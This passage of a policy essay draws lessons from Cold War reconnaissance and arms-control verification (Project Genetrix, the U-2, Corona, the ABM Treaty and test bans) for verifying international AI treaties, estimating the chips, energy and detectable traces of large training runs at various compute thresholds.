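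The Americans could not watch what was happening to the balloons. Radar in western Europe could observe the first stretch of the flight, and after that they had to wait for the beacon, which came on several days after the launch. A Canadian radar station at Metz, in France, recorded a hostile aircraft heading for a balloon on 11 January, the second day. On 25 January the station recorded that the reaction to the balloons had been negligible, and the extra fighters on standby there stood down. Strategic Air Command later dated the collapse from that same day.

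Strategic Air Command considered bad trajectories, dead transmitters, faulty ballast valves, and pinholes that let the gas leak out over several hours, and judged that even together these could not account for so many losses. It concluded that Soviet forces had brought down most of the missing balloons. It had no direct evidence for most of the individual losses, and this explanation reflected better on the equipment than the alternatives did. Crews had also begun launching in fog and light rain or snow to meet their quotas, which probably added to the losses. Still, the basic equipment did not change after 25 January, and it is hard to think of a fault that would suddenly cut the recovery rate by a factor of nearly twenty.

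The balloons were easier to shoot down than their designers intended. When Eisenhower approved the flights, he had the Air Force keep them below 55,000 feet, although the larger type could float at 75,000 or more. *Reconnaissance Balloons (WS-119L / WS-461L)* reports that he did not want to give the Soviet Union a reason to develop higher-flying interceptors and missiles before the U-2 spy plane was ready. Carpenter wonders whether he also thought the flights would seem less provocative if Soviet pilots had a chance of hitting the balloons. Strategic Air Command acknowledged knowing beforehand that Soviet fighters could reach 55,000 feet.

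The balloons also sank every day. The morning sun warmed the gas, and some of it spilled out of the full balloon. When the remaining gas cooled, it shrank and gave less lift. If it cooled from 240 to 225 kelvin, it would shrink to 225 ÷ 240, or about 94 per cent, of its former volume, and the balloon would have to drop about 6 per cent of its weight to stop sinking. Over seven nights it would have to drop more than a third. In practice the balloons sank to between 40,000 and 45,000 feet shortly after noon, where the valves began releasing steel dust. Soviet fighters attacked around dawn and in the late afternoon, when the balloons were low and the slanting sunlight made the plastic shine.

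This daily loss of gas and ballast would have brought down some balloons even if no fighters had attacked them. The balloons could fly for at most seven or eight days and the crossing took seven to ten, so a slow wind could keep them from completing it. Once a balloon had used up its ballast and sunk below 30,000 feet, it automatically released its gondola, wherever it was. Robert Craig Johnson, another contributor to *Giebelstadt, West Germany*, writes that this often happened over the Soviet Far East, near the end of the crossing.

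Radar made the fighters' task easier. Polyethylene hardly reflects radar, but metal does, and the gondola hung from long metal bars. The engineers had also added a metal pole to help crews retrieve it from the sea. Radar had apparently tracked the balloons poorly in trials over the United States, but once the operation began, American radars in Europe followed them up to 150 miles beyond the border. Strategic Air Command had to assume that Soviet radars could track them equally well.

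In response, the Genetrix team raised the balloons as far as the altitude limit allowed, delayed the radio beacons so that Soviet forces could not home in on them, and planned to remove the pole. It also asked the Air Force to raise or remove the limit. Eisenhower stopped the launches on 6 February, after a Soviet protest, before all of these changes could take effect.

Genetrix recovered one camera in five from the balloons launched in its first two weeks, but far fewer from the next batch. Estimates of how well a sensor can find data centres could similarly go out of date if researchers make them before the monitored state has a reason to hide anything.

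### What the photographs showed

The 40 cameras brought back more than 13,000 usable exposures, about 1 per cent of the number the planners had forecast. The exposures covered about 1.9 million square miles, or about 1.7 million after allowing for overlap. Only 1.12 million of those were in the Soviet Union and China. That was about 9 per cent of the two countries' combined area of a little over 12 million square miles, though several accounts give 8 per cent and SPYSCAPE's *Project Genetrix*, citing Burnett, gives "almost 10 percent".

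That 9 per cent was unrepresentative. Winter weather disrupted launches at every site except the one in Turkey, and most of the recovered gondolas had been launched there. Balloons from Turkey took a southerly route, so the pictures showed a good deal of Siberia and China but little of European Russia. Pedlow and Welzenbach write that many balloons drifted across the Black Sea and the deserts of China, missing the main targets farther north. Many of the recovered pictures showed only clouds.

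The one major discovery was a large nuclear complex near Dodonovo, in Siberia. The photograph printed in the CIA's history has labels for a nuclear storage area and a "head frame area" (a head frame is the tower over a mine shaft). In verification terms, the camera detected a big construction project, and analysts then identified it as a nuclear plant from the picture. By chance, a balloon had drifted past in daylight with a clear enough view, and it happened to be one of the few that were recovered.

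The ordinary pictures became more useful with time. The CIA's historians describe them as a baseline for all later overhead photography. If a 1956 picture showed empty forest where a U-2 or a satellite photographed a building site a few years later, analysts could tell that the work was new. A government that expects to monitor data centres could build the same kind of record before any treaty exists.

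Some of the best results came from tracking the balloons rather than from their cameras. American and NATO radars followed the balloons as far as they could, which gave meteorologists the most accurate record yet of winds at that height. The meteorologists later used this record to plan routes for the U-2. Listening posts around the Soviet border also picked up signals from the radars that were tracking the balloons. The Soviet Union and its allies could not hunt the balloons without revealing to analysts, through these signals, how accurately their radars could follow a target, how one station passed it on to the next, and how high their fighters could go to intercept it.

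According to Pedlow and Welzenbach, the balloons also revealed Soviet radars by a lucky accident. The steel bar that held up the gondola was 91 centimetres long, which they say matched the wavelength of a Soviet radar that NATO called TOKEN, so the bar resonated when the radar's pulses struck it. This let American and NATO operators locate a number of TOKEN radars they had not known about. The explanation can't be right as it stands, because they describe TOKEN as an S-band radar, and S-band wavelengths run from about 7.5 to 15 centimetres. The discovery itself is still believable, because a steel bar reflects waves of that length strongly when it is side-on to the beam.

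### A camera that could not choose where to go

Once a balloon was in the air, nobody could steer it. The launch crews could pick the site, the day and, within limits, the altitude, but the wind determined the route. The crews could not send a camera over a particular factory, or send another a month later to see whether the factory had grown.

A treaty verifier would often need to do both. If states had to register their large computing clusters, a drifting camera might come across an unregistered one, as a balloon came across Dodonovo. But it could not be steered to a particular registered site to check it, and pictures of 9 per cent of a country could not show that the register was complete.

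More balloons would have helped only slowly. Suppose, generously, that the tracks had been scattered at random, so that each operation the size of Genetrix had a 9 per cent chance of photographing any given site. After k such operations, the chance of having at least one picture of the site would be

1 − 0.91^k

To reach 90 per cent, k has to be a little over 24, which means about 12,600 launches. The chance of photographing the same site in two consecutive operations, to compare the pictures, would be 0.09 × 0.09, or less than 1 in 100. Even these figures assume that balloons would keep getting through at their average rate for January and February, but by the end of January almost none were getting through.

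## Facing protest and the law once the monitoring is known

By early February 1956 Soviet fighters were stopping nearly all the Genetrix balloons, but Eisenhower ended the launches because of the protests. A government that monitors another country without its consent has to expect to be found out, so it needs to know beforehand what it will say and whether the monitoring is legal.

### The weather story

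The Air Force had prepared for the balloons to be discovered. In its *Circular Airgram From the Department of State to Certain Diplomatic Missions*, the State Department warned 41 missions in Europe, the Middle East and Asia that stray balloons might land near them. Air attachés would brief diplomats on a cover story, to be used only when Washington authorised it. Of the 2,700 balloons then planned, 200 were to carry equipment for intercepting electronic signals, which would have been hard to pass off as scientific.

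According to the cover story, the balloons were doing weather research connected with the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide scientific programme. The programme was not due to start until July 1957, eighteen months after the first launch.

On 5 February Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, complained to the American ambassador of "a gross violation of Soviet airspace" and demanded that the flights stop. China's foreign ministry made a similar charge. Two days later, according to CAFE, a politics and history publisher, reporters asked Secretary of State John Foster Dulles twenty questions about the balloons at his weekly press conference. Dulles admitted that the balloons carried cameras. The cameras pointed at the ground, but he said they were for photographing the sky and would pick up anything significant on the ground only by accident.

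Soviet officials then invited foreign reporters to a palace in Moscow and showed them more than 50 deflated balloons with their equipment, which a Soviet colonel called "a flying camera". They had also developed some of the film. It included pictures of Turkish airfields, according to Terrill's history of the Air Force's part in making space law. On 18 February Gromyko offered to hold the same exhibition in New York, Washington, London or Paris. He added that none of the captured balloons carried weather instruments.

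American newspapers mostly believed their government at first, and the *Baltimore Sun* thought the Soviet Union should return the cameras in the interest of science. By 19 February Hanson Baldwin, the *New York Times* military analyst, was arguing that a government unable to give a fair account should say nothing. A treaty verifier has even more reason to follow that advice, because other governments have to take some of its evidence on trust when it accuses a state of a violation. They will be less willing to do so if they have caught the verifier lying about how it collects evidence.

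Eisenhower had doubted the project from the start. Bernau's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* records Secretary Dulles telling his brother Allen, who ran the CIA, that the President was "dubious about it on general principles". Afterwards Eisenhower concluded that the balloons had given "more legitimate grounds for irritation than could be matched by the good obtained". The United States promised to try to avoid further launches that might cross the Soviet Union, but did not apologise. Pedlow and Welzenbach write that CIA officials feared Eisenhower would turn against all overflights, including by the U-2, which was almost ready. When the Air Force proposed higher-flying balloons five weeks later, he replied that he was not interested in any more.

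Eisenhower allowed balloon flights again in 1958, with much the same result. According to The Space Review, the Air Force launched three balloons from an aircraft carrier in the Bering Sea, hoping that they would fly too high for Soviet radar to detect. Eisenhower had forbidden timers that would release the cameras automatically, because a camera might then fall on Soviet territory. The Air Force used the timers anyway and did not reset them when the launch was delayed. One camera landed in Poland and ended up on display in Moscow. Eisenhower suggested firing a few people, and American intelligence sent no more balloons over the Soviet Union while he was in office.

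### The Soviet case and the American one

The Soviet Union had the better legal argument. The parties to the Chicago Convention accept that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its own airspace (*Convention on International Civil Aviation*, 1944, PacLII). Article 3 forbids them to fly military or other state aircraft over another state without permission, and the convention's technical annexes class balloons as aircraft.

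The Soviet Union had not joined the convention, but these two rules refer to every state and to "another State", not just to the parties. *Some Legal Implications of the U-2 and RB-47 Incidents* (1962) adds that no state appeared ever to have challenged Soviet sovereignty over Soviet airspace. That is good evidence of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Some of Dulles's critics relied instead on the convention's rule against pilotless aircraft, which was a weaker argument because that rule protects only the parties' territory.

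The practical complaints were reasonable too. The Soviet Union and its allies said the balloons endangered airliners, and each balloon carried about 1,200 pounds of steel dust at launch. Belgian and Czechoslovak airlines cancelled several flights. The protesters also said the photographs would help choose bombing targets, and the command that ran the balloons did run America's nuclear bombers.

Dulles replied that the ownership of the upper air was "a disputable question". When a reporter asked whether the United States felt it had the right to send balloons around the globe at a certain height, he said yes, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Sent “Weather” Balloons to Spy on China and the Soviet Union* (2023). He also argued that nobody could be sure where a balloon would go. A British newsreel, Learning on Screen's *Soviet Protests U.S. Balloons Endanger Aircraft*, accepted that this complicated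 the issue. But the planners had chosen the season and launch sites so that the wind would carry the balloons across the Soviet Union.

Dulles was right that no treaty fixed where airspace ends, and Terrill notes that the question is still unresolved. But the question hardly mattered for balloons that floated at an average of 45,800 feet, where Soviet pilots were shooting them down. The American position weakened further in March, when the State Department accused the Soviet Union of having flown balloons over Alaska and of wanting "one rule for itself and another for the rest of the world". The accusation assumed a rule against such flights, which could not exist if the upper air belonged to nobody.

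The stronger American argument was political. The United States feared a surprise nuclear attack, and it had already offered a lawful way to guard against one. At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, Eisenhower proposed what became known as Open Skies (Eisenhower, 1955, *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*). The United States and the Soviet Union would give each other complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph their territory from the air. He argued that no disarmament agreement would be sound without enough inspection to support every part of it.

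Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, gave Eisenhower an answer that evening, which Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, describes as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said that the plan would merely help both intelligence services, and that the way to reduce tension was to reduce armaments. Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that he would have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that such photographs were valuable in wartime, and this military value was more or less why they objected to providing them in peacetime.

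The exchange would also have been unequal. Eisenhower remarked a year later that a Russian could buy an air ticket in New York and learn about the whole country. The Soviet Union would have given up its secrecy in return for pictures of places that were already fairly easy to see. In November 1955 its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said that it might consider aerial photography at the "concluding stage" of disarmament, according to a chronology in the archive of the advocacy group ICAAD. The Americans wanted inspection before disarmament, and the Soviets wanted it afterwards. Both positions were reasonable, but a state that refuses inspection does not give anyone the right to inspect it without permission.

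### From the U-2 to Corona

The U-2 first flew over the Soviet Union in July 1956. Eisenhower approved the flights partly because the CIA had long argued that Soviet radar might not notice a plane flying so high. The agency's scientists had concluded in May that Soviet radar would detect it, but the project's leaders apparently paid little attention.

On 5 July, the President ordered the flights suspended if there was any sign that the Soviets had discovered or tracked one (Goodpaster, 1956, *Memorandum for the Record*). CIA officials replied that reports normally took at least 36 hours to arrive. On 10 July the Soviet Government (1956) protested against a "gross violation" of its airspace. By October the President was discouraged and thought the intelligence might not be worth the consequences, according to the Eisenhower Library's *Memorandum for the Record* (1956). Dulles doubted that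 the pictures would stay useful unless the flights continued, but did not think the country could put up with the bad publicity indefinitely. The flights continued, but only a few a year.

On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk. The US government again claimed the flight was for weather research, and Khrushchev then revealed that he had the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, alive. Two of Eisenhower's scientific advisers, James Killian and Edwin Land, had suggested in 1956 that if a plane was lost the government should admit it was guarding against surprise attack, but nobody had taken this up. A summit in Paris collapsed two weeks after the plane was lost, and Eisenhower stopped the overflights.

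The United States did not protest when the Soviet Union shot down Powers's U-2 or tried him for espionage. It did protest when, two months after the U-2 was shot down, a Soviet fighter shot down an RB-47, another American reconnaissance plane, over what the Americans insisted was the open sea. *Some Legal Implications of the U-2 and RB-47 Incidents* attributes the difference to the planes' locations, since both were gathering intelligence. The Soviet Union apparently never objected on legal grounds to aircraft that observed its territory from above the high seas. Both governments therefore accepted that a state could observe another country from outside its territory. Under that rule, Mogul's microphones were lawful because they stayed outside Soviet territory, unlike Genetrix's cameras.

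In August 1960, three months after Powers's flight, an American satellite called Corona returned its first film from orbit. A C-119 caught the capsule in the air, as crews had learned to do for Genetrix, and the camera was closely related to the one that had landed in Poland. That single mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. The Air Force also gave Corona a cover story, presenting it as a scientific programme named Discoverer, so honesty cannot explain why it caused so much less trouble than the balloons.

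Part of the explanation is how orbits work. The time a satellite takes to circle the Earth is

T = 2π × √(r³ ÷ GM)

where r is its distance from the Earth's centre, G is the gravitational constant and M is the Earth's mass. At a height of 200 kilometres this comes to about 88 minutes. The Earth turns by 22 degrees in that time, so the satellite next crosses the equator about 2,500 kilometres farther west. A satellite that passes near the poles soon crosses almost every country. If sovereignty reached that high, nobody could launch one without asking nearly everybody.

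Terrill describes a 1955 report in which Eisenhower's advisers recommended satellites as a way to establish a right of passage for later military ones. The administration planned a scientific satellite partly for that purpose, but the Soviet Union set the precedent first when it launched Sputnik in October 1957 without asking any other country's permission. In 1962 the Soviet Union still wanted the United Nations to ban spying from orbit, but it dropped the demand in 1963, by which time it had its own reconnaissance satellites. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 then ruled out any claim of sovereignty over outer space.

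### Promising not to interfere

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited Soviet and American missile defences, turned this tolerance into an obligation. In the first paragraph of Article XII, each party agrees to use the "national technical means of verification at its disposal" to check compliance, in keeping with generally recognised principles of international law. In the second and third, each promises not to interfere with the other's means when used lawfully, and not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification".

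Article XII does not mention satellites. The United States did not officially admit to photographing other countries from orbit until 1978, and the article's vague wording allowed both governments to protect their satellites without describing them. Because the article refers to international law, the Soviet Union could still have shot down a U-2 over Moscow without breaching it.

The ban on concealment had limits too, since it did not require either side to change its current construction practices. A factory that had always had a roof could keep it. During the 1970s the Soviet Union complained about shelters that American crews put over missile silos while working on them. The Americans said the shelters kept the weather out. The two sides argued the matter in a commission the treaty had created for such questions, and the United States later made the shelters smaller. The treaty lasted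 until the United States withdrew in 2002.

In SALT II, a treaty on long-range missiles that they signed in 1979, the two countries tried to protect a less visible kind of evidence. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as its acceleration and fuel flow to engineers on the ground. This is called telemetry, and a foreign listening post can often pick it up. Analysts can estimate an engine's thrust from its fuel flow, and then work out the missile's mass:

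m = F ÷ a

Here F is the thrust and a is the onboard accelerometer's reading. If the thrust is 100,000 newtons and the reading is 50 metres per second squared, the missile has a mass of 2,000 kilograms at that moment. The mass mattered because SALT II allowed each side only one new type of light land-based missile, and a change of more than 5 per cent in launch weight or throw-weight (roughly the load it could carry) could make a missile count as new.

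Under SALT II each side could encrypt its telemetry, except "whenever such denial impedes verification". The drafters did not list which measurements had to stay readable. If the Americans complained that they needed a particular one, they would reveal what they could intercept and how well they understood it. In the 1980s they accused the Soviet Union of encrypting so much telemetry that they could not properly check whether its SS-25 missile was a forbidden second new type. The Soviet Union said the missile was a modernised version of an old one. SALT II never formally entered into force, though both sides said for some years that they would observe its limits. The limit on encryption had not been enough, so in the START treaty of 1991 the two sides agreed to broadcast nearly all their telemetry unencrypted and to exchange recordings of it.

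### A treaty cut to fit the evidence

The closest precedent for AI is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. A bomb test, like a training run, eventually ends, and the verifier has to detect signs of it before they disappear. The later ABM Treaty and SALT II mostly limited objects that stayed in place for years.

The 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It provided for no inspectors or monitoring stations, so each side relied on its own instruments. The American instruments included air filters like those that had revealed the first Soviet bomb. In the month the treaty took effect, the Americans launched the first Vela satellites, built to detect explosions in space.

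The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground explosions because seismographs could detect many of them but could not always identify them. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every seismograph should be away from the source. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, so the first movement is away from the source in some directions and towards it in others. When the signal is weak, background noise hides this first movement, and the tremor could be either an explosion or an earthquake.

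The Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviets regarded inspectors as spies. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, from early 1959, American officials complain that the Soviets want a veto over every phase of inspection, and discuss falling back on a ban on atmospheric tests alone. Khrushchev turned down that offer in the spring. By early 1963 he was prepared to accept two or three inspections a year, but the Americans were asking for seven.

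The gap between three inspections and seven looks small, and neither number would have given inspectors a good chance of finding a hidden test. If one of 70 unexplained tremors in a year was a bomb and the verifier had no idea which, three inspections would give a 4 per cent chance of visiting the right place, and seven would give 10 per cent. Inspectors would have done better by going to the most suspicious tremors first, but a cheating state would have tried to make its test look like an ordinary tremor.

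The negotiators left out the disputed part, underground testing, and had a treaty within months. This limited the treaty's scope, since about three-quarters of the roughly 1,745 tests that the United States and the Soviet Union carried out during the Cold War were underground. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did not stop either country from developing new bombs.

### Which methods states would tolerate for AI

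AI negotiators could likewise limit only what they could identify by methods both sides already tolerated. A duty to register very large data centres would fit that approach better than a cap on training compute. But developers would then have a reason to move their work into activities the treaty did not cover, as bomb designers did.

The methods a verifier might use differ a good deal in how far they intrude on the monitored state:

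| Method, least intrusive first | Legal position | Closer precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Images from orbit | Lawful, and states do it to each other every day | Corona |
| Commercial data that anyone can buy | Usually lawful to buy, but the monitored state can restrict sales | Corona, with reservations |
| Aircraft or balloons in national airspace | Unlawful without permission | Genetrix |
| Human sources | A crime in the monitored state, though no treaty bans peacetime spying in general | Genetrix |
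| Intrusion into computer networks | A crime in the monitored state, and disputed in international law | Genetrix, with greater risks |

Satellite images have the strongest claim to protection. A clause like Article XII, which researchers have already begun to draft for AI, could forbid states from dazzling the satellites or deliberately hiding data centres from them. It would probably do little about ordinary buildings, since companies have always kept their servers indoors and an exception for existing construction practices would let them continue. Building a data centre inside a mountain to hide it from satellites would be a breach, if the verifier could show that the builders chose the site for that reason.

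Commercial data might include electricity-market figures, shipping records and planning applications. A foreign government could buy it without entering anyone's territory or using a cover story. But someone in the monitored state has to collect and sell these records, and could go to prison for it, a risk that Corona satellites did not create for Soviet citizens. In 2023 China widened its law against espionage, and a leading Chinese data company restricted what foreign customers could see. Access could be cut off just when a treaty made the data valuable, unless the treaty required the parties to keep it available.

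Airspace law has not become more permissive since 1956. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon off South Carolina, after it had drifted across the United States. The American military said the balloon was "within sovereign U.S. airspace", although it was at about 60,000 feet, higher than Eisenhower had let the Genetrix balloons fly. China said it was a civilian airship doing mainly meteorological research. China objected to the shooting but did not repeat Dulles's argument about the upper air, and HistoryNet quotes it as saying that it had "no intention of infringing" on anyone's airspace. Chinese satellites kept passing over the United States, and nobody shot at them. An aircraft that took thermal pictures of data centres from inside a country's borders would be treated as the balloon was, whatever its purpose. It could lawfully take pictures from over the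 high seas, but only of sites near the coast.

Human sources can report things that cameras can't show, such as the purpose of a training run. An employee who comes forward unprompted is less provocative than one recruited by a foreign agency, but the monitored state may well punish both in the same way. A treaty could protect people who report violations, but only if that state agreed to it.

Intrusion into a data centre's network might provide the best evidence, because the network holds records of what the chips are running, but it also carries the greatest risk of misunderstanding. Someone who can read those records may also be able to copy the model or sabotage the training, and a company that discovers an intruder cannot easily tell whether they came to monitor, copy or sabotage. Khrushchev raised the same problem about aerial photographs, which could be used to reassure a country or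 to help bomb it, although the camera itself, unlike a network intruder, could not damage what it photographed.

The evidence would also be awkward to use. A government that presented stolen records to support an accusation would reveal how it got them and lose its access, as the Americans risked doing when they complained about telemetry. Governments will no doubt break into each other's networks anyway, and what they find may help them decide where to point a satellite. But they should not sign a treaty that they could verify only with stolen records.

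## Working out what a training run gives off

A treaty that relies on methods both sides tolerate works only if those methods have something to detect. In 1949 the wind carried radioactive debris to American aircraft, and in 1956 a few balloon cameras came back with film. The debris came from the Soviet bomb test itself, while the film was a record made by the observer's equipment. An outsider can collect one of these kinds of evidence about an AI training run, and to some extent the other.

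Observers have to supply their own means of recording what an activity gives off or reflects. The Soviet bomb produced a cloud of debris whether or not anyone was there to sample it, and filter paper on the B-29s collected some of that debris. The nuclear complex near Dodonovo reflected sunlight, which a passing American camera recorded on film. No activity produces its own film, so the lack of it is no special difficulty with AI. A verifier can record anything that gets out of the building, whether in a photograph, a log of electricity readings or a table of chip imports.

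A large training run can give off a visible plume. Chips turn practically all the electricity they draw into heat, which the building has to get rid of. If a site drawing 400 megawatts (MW) did all its cooling by evaporating water, it would release about 165 kilograms of vapour a second, and on a cold day anyone nearby could see the cloud. But the cloud would contain only water and would be the same if the chips were answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather, whereas the debris of 1949 contained a mixture of fragments that only a bomb could have made.

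### What gets out of the building

Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods by whose cooperation the verifier needs. Five need none from the suspected state, three need its permission, and two need rules for the makers of advanced chips. A verifier also has to know what each trace could prove. It might reveal that a facility exists, how large it is, or what it is computing:

| Trace | The facility | Its size | The computation |
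|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand | Yes, if the verifier can get readings | Yes, as an upper limit | No, apart from hints in how demand fluctuates |
| Waste heat | Yes, unless the builders disguise it | Roughly | No |
| Buildings and cooling plant | Yes | Roughly, and only its capacity | No |
| Chip purchases | Only the country or the buyer | Only the total stock | No |
| Network traffic | Sometimes | Poorly | Possibly, but only from inside |
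| Staff | Yes, if someone talks | Yes, if someone talks | Yes, if someone talks |
| Money | Only the buyer or the supplier | Roughly | No |

A data centre turns the electricity it uses into heat, so a power reading and a heat reading that agree are weaker evidence than they seem. But a site that gives off much more heat than its grid connection could account for probably has its own generator. Wasil and colleagues suggest measuring consumption with devices on the grid, or obtaining grid data by espionage, and converting the energy into an estimate of FLOP. They warn that coarse readings may reveal only large violations. A state could also put the data centre inside a power plant, where heat and heavy cables attract no attention, or pump the heat into a large body of water. Satellites can observe buildings and cooling equipment as well as heat, but a cooling system indicates only how much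 computing a site could support, and an operator may leave half the chips idle.

Chips can be traced before anyone switches them on. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to trying to find secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, so the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, while a developer may be able to spread one training run over many buildings. Trade records already show roughly where chips go. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

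The same kind of data can expose smuggling. Stewart (2026) describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. That sum would buy some 96,000 Nvidia H100s at about $31,000 each. Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. The records show that many chips probably went missing, but not which building they ended up in.

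Even a complete list of chip owners would not always show which developers use the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says that some developers mainly rent their computing power, so the purchase records would identify a cloud company instead. Most AI chips are also not used for frontier work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most computing power together probably used less than half.

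Spending is similarly limited as evidence. According to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure was $433 million for the whole of 2023 and almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anyone who saw those payments would know that Anthropic was operating on a huge scale, but not how much of the money went on training.

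Of the physical signals, network traffic comes closest to identifying the computation. During training, chips share corrections to the model's parameters. For a model with 350 billion parameters, one full set of corrections takes up about 700 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and the chips exchange such a set repeatedly. During inference, a thousand-token answer takes up only a few kilobytes. Someone who could measure the traffic between groups of chips would therefore have a good chance of telling a large pretraining run from ordinary inference. But when the run is in one building, that traffic stays on the cables inside it, so somebody has to go in to install the network taps that Baker and colleagues describe.

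A run's staff leave traces too. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. An intelligence agency could keep track of a group that small, and might notice if many of them stopped publishing or moved to the same town, as physicists did during the Second World War. That would be only a clue, and to learn about a particular run the agency would need someone on the team to talk. Wasil and colleagues expect a cheating state to keep the team small and secretive.

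Outsiders now learn about large training runs mostly because companies announce them, which no company would do for a forbidden run. The chronology *GPT 6* quotes OpenAI's chief executive telling a conference on 12 March 2026 that the company was training, at its site in Abilene, Texas, what he thought would be the best model in the world. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that Huang said in September that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips.

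So no physical trace that normally leaves the building can identify the computation the way debris identified the bomb in 1949. Inspectors who went inside would not automatically find one either, because a row of chips looks the same whatever it is computing. Wasil and colleagues think that inspectors would probably need chips with activity logs to detect an unauthorised run.

### How much energy a run needs

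The strength of the electrical and thermal traces depends on the size of the run. Its energy use is

E = (C ÷ r) × P

Here C is the training compute, r is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second, and P is the power each chip needs, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. Dividing C by r gives chip-seconds, the number of chips multiplied by the number of seconds they run.

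Take a run of 10^27 FLOP on H100s. At 40 per cent of its rated speed an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and with all equipment included it needs about 1.4 kilowatts (kW). The run takes

10^27 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^12 chip-seconds

At 1,400 joules per chip-second, that comes to 3.5 × 10^15 joules, or about 1 terawatt-hour (TWh), a billion kilowatt-hours. To finish in 100 days, the developer needs about 290,000 chips drawing about 400 MW, roughly as much power as 330,000 American homes use. A run of 10^24 FLOP, a thousand times smaller, needs about 290 chips and 0.4 MW, as much power as 330 homes use.

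Newer chips need less energy for the same work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures computing power in H100-equivalents, where a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. It estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents and 0.2 gigawatts of power in 2023, and 1.7 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. Power per H100-equivalent therefore fell from about 1.9 kW to about 1.1 kW. At 1.1 kW, the run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 0.76 TWh, or 320 MW for 100 days.

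That is an average for a company that still uses older chips. A Blackwell chip does about two and a half times the work of an H100 and needs perhaps 2 kW with everything included. With Blackwell chips alone, the same run would take about 116,000 chips and 230 MW for 100 days, or 0.56 TWh. Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones could nearly halve this again, because the chips process them about twice as fast.

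The smaller run, at 10^24 operations, would be almost undetectable from a distance. Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72, each rack about the size of a wardrobe. Two racks could finish the run in 80 days while drawing less than 0.3 MW.

To estimate computation from an electricity reading, a verifier has to know which chips a site uses. A site that draws 400 MW for 100 days could have performed about 10^27 floating-point operations with H100s, or about 1.7 × 10^27 with Blackwell chips. Even when the chips are counted correctly, the estimate depends on how fast they are assumed to run. In an estimate of how big a national American AI project could get, Epoch AI calculates that 27 million H100-equivalents running for 100 days would perform about 3 × 10^29 operations. At the speed assumed in the H100 example, the same chips would perform about 9 × 10^28, roughly a third as many.

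### What different thresholds leave to detect

Existing laws set their thresholds fairly high. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risks, which brings extra duties for its developer. SB 53, a California transparency law from 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order, which his successor revoked. These rules allow training above the threshold, and a government can demand records from companies in its jurisdiction, so it does not have to detect the run from outside.

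Treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), even though they would have to work between governments that distrust each other. Some would count only pretraining, while others would include later training or even the computing used to run the model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review its threshold.

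Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, have drafted one of the strictest treaties. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10^23. Their examples of near-frontier models from 2025 used several times the main limit, with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, though they describe many such models as only slightly above it.

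The draft would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and by the figures in the H100 example they draw about 22 kW, as much as one mid-speed charger for an electric car. Scher and colleagues estimate that such a cluster would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, which is right for 8-bit arithmetic at half the rated speed. At the slower rate used here, it would take 18 days.

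The threshold decides whether remote instruments have anything to detect:

| Training compute | Where the figure comes from | H100s needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring begins under the draft superintelligence treaty | 3 | 4 kW |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban begins under the same draft | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | Extra duties under the EU's AI Act | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | Californian transparency law | 29,000 | 40 MW |
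| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model | 145,000 | 200 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | Worked example | 290,000 | 400 MW |

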